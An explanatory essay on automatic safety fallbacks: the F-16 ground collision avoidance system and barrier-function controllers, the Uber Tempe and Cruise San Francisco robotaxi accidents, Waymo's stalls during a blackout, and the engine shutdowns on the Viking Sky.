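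According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the automatic system with Lockheed Martin, ground collisions account for about half of all F-16 losses and 75 percent of pilot deaths. Older systems only warn the pilot, which does not help someone who has fainted in a hard turn. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that found such a faint incapacitates a pilot for a total of 28 seconds.

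### From prediction to recovery

The F-16 has a single recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up. openGCAS's *GCAS details*, a page from an open-source project that is building a civil version, explains how such a system decides when to begin:

1. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. It uses a model fitted to recorded recoveries, together with the current speed, bank angle, rate of descent, weight and wind.
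2. It looks up the highest terrain around each point of that path in a stored map.
3. It adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet (about 60 metres) to cover errors in position, prediction and map, and the height lost while the computers react.
4. If the whole path clears the terrain and the buffer, the pilot keeps control and the system makes a new prediction.
5. If any point does not clear, the system checks that its sensors work and that the aircraft is not landing. It then takes control and flies the recovery.
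6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system hands control back.

An aircraft can therefore fly straight at a mountain for some time without triggering the system, because only the recovery path counts. The height at which the system acts varies with the dive. If the speed v stays constant and the pull reaches full strength at once, a recovery from a dive at angle θ loses

height lost = (v²/g) · ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1))

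where n is the load factor, the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. Suppose an aircraft dives at 200 metres per second and 30 degrees, so that it loses 100 metres of height every second. A pull at 5 g takes 134 metres. With another 100 metres for a second of rolling and 60 for the buffer, the recovery must begin about 290 metres above the ground, or 2.9 seconds before impact. At 2 g the pull alone takes 513 metres, so the recovery must begin 6.7 seconds before impact. A harder pull lets the system wait longer.

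Popular Science describes two cases in which the system saved a pilot who had fainted over a Nevada test range. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet (790 metres) above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete it.

### Fielding and saves

The Air Force tested the system on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to its Air Combat Command. The tests ended in 2010. Installation on the F-16 Block 40 and 50 fleets began in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months. The first was making a steep strafing attack when the system pulled his aircraft out of the dive, a split second before it would have hit the ground.

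The most recent dated Air Force figure is from April 2022, when the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. The pilot count is probably higher because some F-16s have two seats.

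The F-35 also received the system in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel's F-16s will soon have it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Taiwan may have to wait until 2028 for Auto GCAS on its older F-16s. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that their analogue flight controls make installation difficult. One of these aircraft disappeared on a night mission in January 2026, after its pilot reported that a computer fault had left him unable to see his flight path and altitude. It is unclear whether Auto GCAS would have helped, because the pilot also reported that he was ejecting, and the system would have switched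 itself off if the fault had corrupted the data it relies on.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

openGCAS's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* lists three requirements in order of priority, and says the F-16 uses the same order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The system's purpose, preventing ground collisions, comes last because the pilot is already flying the aircraft, usually safely. If the system wrongly takes control, it can fly a healthy aircraft into the ground, but failing to act when needed leaves the pilot no worse off than without the system. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a proposal for certifying such systems on small civil aircraft, cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about accidents that safety systems cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration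 (FAA) sponsored the proposal but has not adopted it as policy.

The second requirement comes before the third because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. Suppose a system could prevent 98 percent of ground collisions, but unnecessary recoveries led pilots to switch it off in 30 percent of the flights where it was needed. It would prevent only 69 percent. A system that could prevent 90 percent and always stayed on would save more people. An unexpected pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot, or spoil an attack in combat.

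LeClair and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unwanted activation. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but the recovery is unnecessary or too early. An erroneous activation results from a fault, such as an error in the terrain map, and can create a danger where there was none.

Altunkaya and Özkol define a nuisance-free recovery as one that is "timely and aggressive". The aircraft's closest approach to the ground must equal the buffer, and at least one control must be at its limit until the aircraft reaches that point. A pilot who could have pulled up later and harder would regard a gentler recovery as an interruption.

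### The accidents this order accepts

Taken literally, a strict order would forbid the system from ever acting. Every recovery carries some risk of harm, while leaving the pilot in control adds none. The first two requirements must therefore work as thresholds, like those that Wongpiromsarn added to rulebooks. LeClair and colleagues propose these limits, most of which they adapt from the rules for systems that keep aircraft apart in the air:

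| Event | Most often it may happen |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation, cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains | Once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Nuisance activation, flying continuously low over mountains | Once in 10 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, en route | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| The same, near an airport | Once in 10,000 flight hours |
| Failed attempt to clear the terrain | Once in 1,000 flight hours |

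The limit for erroneous activations is less strict than it looks. US general aviation, mostly small private aircraft, had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), another FAA-sponsored study, cites an estimate that Auto GCAS could prevent up to 26 percent of them, or about one accident in 400,000 hours. Over the same number of hours, the en-route limit would allow four erroneous activations that create a risk of collision. If more than one in four of these ended in a fatal crash, the system would cause more fatal accidents than it prevented. LeClair and colleagues expect that in clear daylight pilots would usually disconnect a faulty system in time, but acknowledge that this is harder in cloud.

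This order of priorities leaves several kinds of accident possible. The system does not act when its sensor data is judged unreliable, even if the aircraft is about to crash. It also does not act when it classifies a descent as a landing, so an aircraft with its wheels down can still hit a hill short of the runway. Some recoveries begin correctly but fail, and a few activations may themselves cause a crash.

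LeClair and colleagues combine these in a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (collisions not preventable + failed recoveries + collisions caused) / collisions without the system

A ratio below 1 means the system makes flying safer overall. But the ratio gives equal weight to collisions the system causes and collisions it fails to prevent, even though "do no harm" is the first priority. Suppose there would be 100 collisions without any system. One design prevents 80 and causes 10, for a ratio of 0.30. Another prevents 65 and causes none, for a ratio of 0.35. The first design has the better ratio, even though the second is better under the "do no harm" priority. The separate limits in the table partly correct for this, because LeClair and colleagues think collisions the system causes should be much rarer than those it fails to prevent.

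### Small civil aircraft

Ground collisions kill about 100 people a year in small aircraft in the United States, according to openGCAS. These aircraft are harder to protect than fighters because they climb poorly and their autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. But they fly slowly and can turn tightly, so the civil system predicts a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It waits until none of them clears the terrain and the buffer, then flies the one that remained clear the longest. openGCAS calls this rule "last man standing".

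Hook and colleagues evaluated NASA's version for a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft. It prevented 98.45 percent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations. Many of the failures happened near stalling speed in steep mountains. Left turns were the least reliable manoeuvre, at 96.61 percent, compared with 98.78 percent for right turns. Hook and colleagues had already found that the system predicted left turns less accurately.

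The system did much worse at avoiding nuisance activations. Hook and colleagues ran it on position records from more than 8,000 flights around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles. It would have taken control unnecessarily at least once in 34.05 percent of them, mostly near airports and often when pilots were practising landings. The flights totalled just over 3,000 hours, so there was roughly one flight with an unnecessary activation for every hour flown. Some of these activations may be due to the data, because the researchers had to reconstruct bank and pitch angles that were missing from the records.

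LeClair and colleagues, by contrast, report few nuisance activations in 53 test flights with another version of NASA's software. But those flights totaled only 61.3 hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that nuisance activations happen less than once in 1,000 hours, a test needs about 3,000 hours without any. The tests were more useful for showing that the software could work with a commercially available autopilot. They also revealed critical deficiencies in the software.

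A protection rate of 98.45 percent would be excellent for an unconscious pilot but poor if the system took over from alert pilots who would nearly always recover by themselves. LeClair and colleagues therefore want the system to wait until it is less likely to fail than the pilot. They measure the wait by how many seconds the pilot has left to begin a recovery. Air Force test crews treat more than 8 seconds as routine and less than 2.5 as high risk, and below 1.5 seconds they require a trusted automatic recovery system. LeClair and colleagues consider activation with 4 to 10 seconds left acceptable for a civil pilot who is unaware of the danger.

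### Backup controllers and recoverable states

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a main controller and switches to a simpler, trusted backup before it is too late. In the F-16 the main controller is the pilot, but it could also be a learned policy that nobody can fully verify. The theory needs three things:

- A backup controller, which is a fixed rule that gives an action within the actuator limits for every state.
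- A backup set, which contains only safe states and which the system never leaves under the backup controller. For an aircraft, this might be a wings-level climb above all the terrain within range.
- A time T within which the backup has to reach that set.

A state is recoverable if the backup would keep the system safe for the next T seconds and bring it into the backup set by the end. To turn this into a barrier function, let h be the height above the terrain and buffer, and let h_b be a function that is non-negative inside the backup set. The controller simulates the backup from the current state and takes the smallest margin it finds:

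H = the lower of (the smallest h along the predicted path) and (h_b at time T)

H is non-negative when the state is recoverable. The barrier quadratic program picks the action closest to the nominal command among those that satisfy dH/dt ≥ −α(H).

This program always has a solution while H is non-negative, because the backup action is one. If the controller applies the backup action, the aircraft moves along the path the controller has already checked. The rest of that path is still clear, and the new stretch at the end lies in the backup set, where the aircraft is climbing. The smallest margin therefore does not shrink, so dH/dt is zero or positive and satisfies the condition at any gain. The recoverable states form a controlled invariant set, and the engineer does not need a formula for it.

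For some machines the margin can still shrink inside the backup set. The argument then shows only that H cannot become negative, and α must be large enough to let H fall as fast as it would under the backup.

A similar problem arises if the program imposes a separate condition at each point of the predicted path, as it often does in practice. If the aircraft in the dive above already has its wings level and is 150 metres above the buffer, a 5 g pull would take 134 metres and leave 16 to spare. But with a gain of 0.5 per second, the condition on its current height allows a descent of only 75 metres per second, and the aircraft is descending at 100. The program has no solution even though the backup works. This is representational infeasibility, and a larger gain removes it.

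### What the guarantee costs

The first drawback is that the set contains only states from which the chosen backup works. Suppose a light aircraft flies at 60 metres per second towards a ridge 100 metres above it and can climb at an angle of 5 degrees. If its only backup is a straight climb, it must start climbing about 1,140 metres, or 19 seconds, before the ridge. At a bank of 45 degrees it could turn within 367 metres, so if the valley is wide enough, it could safely continue for another 13 seconds before turning.

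The second drawback comes from the barrier condition, which limits how fast H may fall before it reaches zero. In the 30-degree dive, H falls by 100 metres per second. With a gain of 0.5, the program begins to correct the pilot when H is 200 metres, two seconds before a system that switches to the backup at H = 0 would act, and a pilot would probably find that a nuisance. With a gain of 5, the correction begins only 0.2 seconds before the switch would, but it is much more abrupt.

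An abrupt switch is better than a gradual correction for fighter pilots, who dive at targets on purpose, because it leaves their commands untouched until the last moment. A gradual correction may suit a robot or a passenger car, where small early adjustments aren't a problem.

### A barrier function without prediction

Altunkaya and Özkol try to get late, hard recoveries from a barrier QP without predicting the recovery path, because that prediction takes a lot of computation. Their barrier function b is the current height above the terrain plus a buffer of 100 metres. The pitch rate, which is how fast the nose rises, affects only the second derivative of b, so the condition is

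d²b/dt² + k₂·db/dt + k₁·b ≥ 0

The program picks the pitch rate closest to the pilot's command that satisfies this constraint. The gains k₁ and k₂ determine how late and how hard the aircraft pulls up, and an optimisation computes them in advance for different bank angles, pitch angles and speeds. When the program overrides the pilot, a second program rolls the wings level. A third program reduces the pitch rate if it would stall or overload the aircraft.

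The method avoided a collision in 849 of 850 simulated F-16 dives over flat ground. The dives began at random heights between 1,000 and 5,000 metres and speeds between 200 and 350 metres per second, with the nose 10 to 75 degrees down.

The one failure began at an altitude of 1,121 metres and a speed of 330 metres per second, with the aircraft's nose 65 degrees down and its wings banked 97 degrees. By the formula above, a 9 g pull from that dive takes about 770 metres. That leaves 350 metres, or a little over a second, to roll level and build up to 9 g. The aircraft was probably unrecoverable from the start, so this failure does not show a fault in the controller. But the success rate then depends heavily on how many unrecoverable or easy dives the random sample contains.

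The evidence that the method avoids nuisance activations is weaker. Altunkaya and Özkol compare the shape of each recovery command with an ideal one, using a measure that ignores when the command begins and how strong it is. Timing and strength therefore have to be judged from other measurements, such as the lowest height, which averaged 100 metres, the same as the buffer. More importantly, every random test was a dive that needed a recovery. None was an ordinary flight, the kind on which Hook and colleagues ran the system to find their nuisance activations.

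Unlike a barrier built on a backup, this one has no action known to satisfy it. Altunkaya and Özkol do not prove that there is always a pitch rate within the aircraft's limits that satisfies the barrier condition, and the third program can reduce the pitch rate below what the ground condition requires. That is consistent with "do no harm", since overloading the wings could destroy the aircraft, but it means the barrier condition does not guarantee that the aircraft clears the ground.

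### Larger sets and imperfect models

Using several backups makes the recoverable set larger. A state is then safe if at least one backup works from it, and following that backup keeps the system in the set. The barrier QP needs to satisfy the condition for only one backup, so the controller can solve it once for each backup that still works and use the result closest to the nominal command. The civil "last man standing" rule does the same by switching. LeClair and colleagues found that a system with several escape paths may be able to keep nuisance activations rare with a much weaker pull than they had expected. Each added manoeuvre requires one more prediction.

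An engineer can also enlarge the backup set or allow more time to reach it. More time can add slow recoveries to those that count, and it never rules out a state that already counted as recoverable, because the backup keeps the system in the backup set once it gets there. An optimiser can also search for a better backup, for example by adjusting how hard the aircraft pulls or turns within the actuator limits.

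The guarantee holds only if the system starts in the recoverable set and the model is right. The failed F-16 dive broke the first condition. The second is never exactly true, so designers add a margin for model errors, but the margin grows quickly with the length of the prediction. If a disturbance pushes the state off course at a rate of at most d, and the dynamics can amplify an existing error at a rate of at most L, then after T seconds the error is at most

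(d/L)·(e^(LT) − 1)

With d = 1 and L = 0.5, the bound is 3.4 after 2 seconds and 295 after 10 seconds. A longer prediction can therefore shrink the guaranteed set once the margin is included, even though it would enlarge the set if the model were perfect.

The system also needs a margin for errors in measuring the aircraft's state. If the diving aircraft is 5 percent faster than its sensors indicate, it loses 14 metres more altitude during the 5 g pull. Auto GCAS covers both kinds of error with its terrain buffer. The buffer can stay small because the F-16's recovery is short and engineers can fit the model to recorded flights.

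Braking a car is a backup manoeuvre of the same kind, and the "optimal" barrier for cruise control already works this way for a lead car at constant speed. The main uncertainty is the road surface. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but 50 metres if a wet road allows only 4. A controller that assumes a dry road calculates that a car 30 metres from an obstacle can stop with 5 metres to spare. If the road is wet, braking should have begun 20 metres earlier, but the barrier QP still has a solution, so checking its feasibility would not detect the error.

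## The Tempe and San Francisco accidents and the limits of stopping

A controller that assumes a dry road will overestimate how well the car can brake on a slippery one. It can also misjudge what is in front of the car or underneath it. Stopping is the simplest backup manoeuvre, but because of such errors the car may brake too late or start moving again too soon. Both have happened with automated cars in the United States, and a third case shows that a cautious stop can itself cause harm.

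### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo that belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. It drove itself, while an operator in the driver's seat had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's changing view of the woman:

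| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (metres per second) | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 19.9 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 20.0 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 20.0 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 20.0 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
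| 2.6 | 19.9 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 19.9 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 19.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 19.3 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman crossing the road early enough, but each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore never detected that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were, and usually that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a rule that puts human life first, like the German one, does not protect a person the software classifies as a bicycle in the next lane.

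At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer past the pedestrian on the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in its path and the plan no longer worked.

### The rule for emergencies

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require the car to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase its braking faster than 5 metres per second squared every second (a limit on jerk). The software then followed these steps:

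1. It suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.
2. If the danger remained, it calculated whether braking within both limits could still prevent the collision.
3. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
4. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

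So the design did include some braking before an unavoidable collision, but it reserved hard braking for collisions that the car could prevent.

In Tempe, the suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, when the alert sounded. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked up about a second before the crash. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 17.4 metres per second (39 miles per hour). The car had lost a little speed by then, mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The NTSB could not tell whether the system's gradual slowdown had also begun.

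Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The designers of the F-16's ground collision system worried similarly about unnecessary recoveries. But an F-16 pilot is normally flying the aircraft, whereas Uber's operator only had to watch. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer.

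### Braking when a collision is unavoidable

The fourth step treats a collision as something that either happens or does not, and ignores how fast the car is going when it happens. A car that starts at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d still has the speed

v_impact = √(v² − 2·a·d)

Jerk limit aside, a car travelling at 19.3 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 26.6 metres to stop. If a person is 27 metres ahead, Uber's rule makes the car brake at that rate and stop just in time. If the person is 26 metres ahead, the same braking would reduce the impact speed to 3 metres per second, about a jogging pace. But because it could not prevent the collision, the rule would make the car slow only gradually and hit the person much faster.

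This is the same mistake as dropping a refinery limit that cannot be met instead of relaxing it. A controller with a slack variable, or with the kinetic-energy measure from the section on rulebooks, would keep braking hard.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22.3 metres from the woman when it recognised the emergency. The next table shows the calculated effect of braking from that moment. The jerk-limited rows start from the mild braking already under way for the turn.

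| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed (metres per second) | Kinetic energy compared with the actual crash |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 17.4 | 100% |
| Up to 7, with Uber's jerk limit of 5 | 13.6 | 61% |
| Up to 7, with a jerk limit of 20 | 9.7 | 31% |
| 7 at once | 7.8 | 20% |
| 9 at once, about the most the road allowed | Stops 1.6 metres short | 0% |

No real brake responds instantly, and with a delay of a tenth of a second, the case in the last row would end in an impact at about 2.5 metres per second. Still, the collision was "unavoidable" mainly because of the limits Uber had set. The 0.3 g limit in the cruise control example also made a collision unavoidable, though it was set for comfort.

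The table also shows that the jerk limit did as much harm as any rule about unavoidable collisions. At 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need more than a second to build up to 7 metres per second squared, which is most of the time available. When the suppression ended, the car was only about 3.5 metres from the woman, and braking at 7 metres per second squared from there would have cut the impact speed only to 16.7 metres per second. The rule against hard braking made little difference by itself in this crash, because the car had already covered the distance in which braking could help during the second of suppression.

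Braking also makes the car arrive later, which gives the other person time to get out of the way. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for which system's braking commands to follow. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. It avoided a collision in 17 variations, because the woman had time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to less than 4.5 metres per second in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower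 speed.

### What changed after Tempe

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time.

Uber removed the suppression period and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, with a rule for which system takes priority. The updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car had two people on board, and a camera monitored whether the driver was watching the road.

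Uber simulated the crash with the new software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. It also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour (11 metres per second). At that speed, a car has more time to check a hazard before it must brake hard, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of the Tempe crash.

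Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to apply for permission to test and explain how they would manage the risk of crashes and inattentive operators. It also asked the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require developers to submit safety assessments, which was voluntary at the time.

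### A car that stopped and then moved

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then started moving again with her underneath it. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. The engineer Philip Koopman reconstructed the accident from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from a law firm and one from an engineering consultancy. According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the sequence was as follows, with times measured from the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian:

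- **7.9 seconds before:** The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal. She crosses the taxi's lane while the taxi accelerates towards her, because its software predicts that she will be gone by the time it arrives. She then stops in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocks her way.
- **2.9 seconds before:** A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 9.7 metres per second. The taxi soon begins to lose track of her.
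- **0.78 seconds before:** She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it.
- **0.25 seconds before:** The taxi's software detects that something is in the way, without identifying it, and commands braking and steering.
- **Contact:** The taxi hits her at 8.3 metres per second, and its left front wheel runs over her.
- **1.78 seconds after:** The taxi comes to a stop.
- **1.83 seconds after:** It starts to pull over, dragging her along.
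- **8.8 seconds after:** It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 3.4 metres per second.

Koopman argues that the taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. The braking required was feasible but left little room for delay. The taxi would have needed to slow at 5.2 metres per second squared if its brakes had acted instantly, and at 8.3 metres per second squared with a delay of 0.3 seconds.

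The second movement is easier to judge. Cruise described the logic behind it in its recall filing for the software, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). After a collision, the software chose whether the car should pull out of traffic or stay where it was, based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software wrongly concluded that the impact was on the side of the car, so the car pulled over.

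The lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could barely detect a person so close to the car, so the software placed her beside it instead of in front. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her lower legs the whole time, but the software did not recognise them. The taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, and an error in its map was part of the reason it moved. It stopped because the trapped woman's body made a wheel slip, which the software interpreted as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

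Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

### The minimal risk condition

The taxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman points out that the term overstates the requirement. The engineering standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Arizona's 2018 executive order on driverless cars used a similar idea, a "reasonably safe state" after a failure of the driving system. In San Francisco, however, the consultants found no hardware or software fault. Every component worked as designed, but the car acted on an incorrect estimate of where the pedestrian was.

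Pulling over after a minor side impact is normally sensible. A car standing in a traffic lane may cause another collision or block an ambulance, and both are less likely at the kerb. If the collision had been a minor side impact, as the taxi's software classified it, pulling over would have made the road safer. Guarantees for backup manoeuvres likewise hold only if the controller's estimate of its starting state is correct.

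So the rule needs to account for the probability that someone is under the car. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until a remote operator has looked at the cameras. Pulling over at once is then better only if that probability is less than 1 in 10,000. The taxi had just braked for something its software treated as a possible person, hit it and lost track of it, so an estimate that low would have been unreasonable.

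Koopman draws a similar conclusion without numbers. He says that a car should not move after a collision until it has unambiguously located everyone nearby, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also thinks a short wait for remote assistance is worth the disruption to traffic. He argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. That is likely, because anyone in the car would have noticed the impact, but the Tempe crash shows that safety drivers are much less reliable at spotting danger beforehand.

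Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The updated software would have kept the taxi stationary after the collision. The recall report does not say whether the new software waits for human approval in other uncertain cases, as Koopman recommends.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days after the suspension. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff.

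### Robotaxis that waited for permission

Koopman suspects that Cruise's design was partly a response to criticism of its earlier stops. Two months before the accident, a long line of stopped Cruise cars had blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach, and the city had complained about cars obstructing emergency crews. This pressure gave Cruise a reason to make its cars clear the road quickly.

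Two years later, on 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, and some stalled at junctions and blocked main roads. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) adds that at least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles.

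Waymo explained the cause in a post that appears in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). Its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can usually cross by themselves, and that Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions. But a car sometimes requests a "confirmation check" first. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

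Asking for confirmation is close to what Koopman recommends after a collision, and it works as long as few cars need help at the same time. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, there is hardly any wait. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by 2 every minute, and after an hour a new request waits 12 minutes. A test with one car at one dark junction would not reveal this delay.

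According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the road might require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent.

During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. Afterwards it announced a software update that would let them cross dark junctions "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025), and promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The update should reduce the number of confirmation requests by having the cars make more decisions without confirmation. Whether that is safe depends on how often the checks had prevented mistakes, which Waymo's statement about the 7,000 crossings does not show.

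Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that, after a failed response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also damage roads and the mobile network, so the cars would need more help when they could not reach anyone.

### One fallback or several

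The simplest fallback is to stop in the lane and stay there. This requires very little information about the surroundings, and engineers can test it thoroughly because the car always does the same thing. Other people can also predict what the car will do. In San Francisco, emergency crews had to contact Cruise's remote staff through the car and ask them to keep it still while the crews freed the pedestrian. If the car had followed a fixed rule to stay stopped, the crews would have known that it would not move.

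A car with several fallbacks needs software to choose among them, and that software can fail even if each fallback works perfectly. It may also have to choose just after a collision, when the car's sensors are least reliable. Cruise's car chose the wrong one of its two options after a collision and dragged a person, which a car that always stayed put after hitting something would not have done.

The argument for several fallbacks is that no single one is safe everywhere. A car that stops in its lane may be on a railway crossing, in front of a fire station or just beyond a bend on a fast road. The right fallback also depends on what the car can still do. Cruise's cars were designed to avoid stopping in places such as junctions if they had lost part of their driving ability, but to stop in their lane if they had lost all of it. A fixed rule would either make a partly working car stop in its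 lane or require manoeuvres that a badly damaged car cannot carry out.

Testing does not decide the case for the fixed rule either, because engineers who can show that a car reliably stops must still show that stopping is acceptable wherever the car may do it. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars failed this second requirement, since a stationary car that was harmless on an ordinary day became an obstacle when many others had stopped too.

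A reasonable compromise is to set the fallback in advance where a wrong choice could be catastrophic and let the car choose in other cases. After any collision that might involve a person, the car would stay still until someone had checked underneath and around it. For a sensor fault on an open road, it could pick the safest stopping place within reach. When remote staff fall behind, a fleet could stop sending cars towards junctions where the traffic lights are out and park those already on their way before they arrive.

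The rule for collisions is based on the fact that driving over someone can't be undone, while a car that waits can usually still pull over later. But waiting can also do permanent harm if the car blocks an ambulance, so even this rule needs remote staff who answer within seconds.

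## Engine protection on the Viking Sky and machines meant to be sacrificed

A robotaxi stops to keep people safe, but many machines also shut down automatically to avoid damage to themselves, which engineers call a protective trip. On 23 March 2019, protective trips shut down every running engine on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* in a storm off the Norwegian coast. The ship, with 1,374 people on board, drifted to within a ship's length of running aground.

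### Three engines short of oil

The fullest account is the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024). The ship's propellers ran on electricity from four diesel generators, one of which had been out of service for a week with a broken turbocharger. Each of the other three drew lubricating oil from a tank below the engine. These tanks contained about 3 cubic metres of oil each, compared with 5.3 to 6.8 when the shipyard delivered the ship two years earlier. As the ship pitched and rolled, the oil moved away from the suction pipes, the pumps drew in air, and the oil pressure fell.

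Each engine had its own protection system. As the pressure fell, the system first sounded an alarm, then reduced the engine's load, then shut the engine down if the pressure was still critically low after four seconds. The delay prevented shutdowns over brief, harmless fluctuations.

- **13:37:** The pressure in engine 4 drops, and the system shifts some of its load to the other engines. The alarm clears within a minute.
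- **13:45:** Engines 4 and 2 shut down within seconds of each other. The ship slows to below 6 knots, which makes its stabilisers retract automatically, so it rolls more.
- **13:56:** The engineers restart engine 2.
- **13:58:** Engines 1 and 2 shut down, and the ship loses propulsion and steering.
- **14:00:** The captain sends a Mayday. The crew drop both anchors, but they do not hold.
- **14:12:** The engineers start pumping oil into the tanks.
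- **14:22:** Engine 2 supplies power again.
- **14:37:** Both propulsion motors are working, and the ship can move ahead at 1 to 5 knots.

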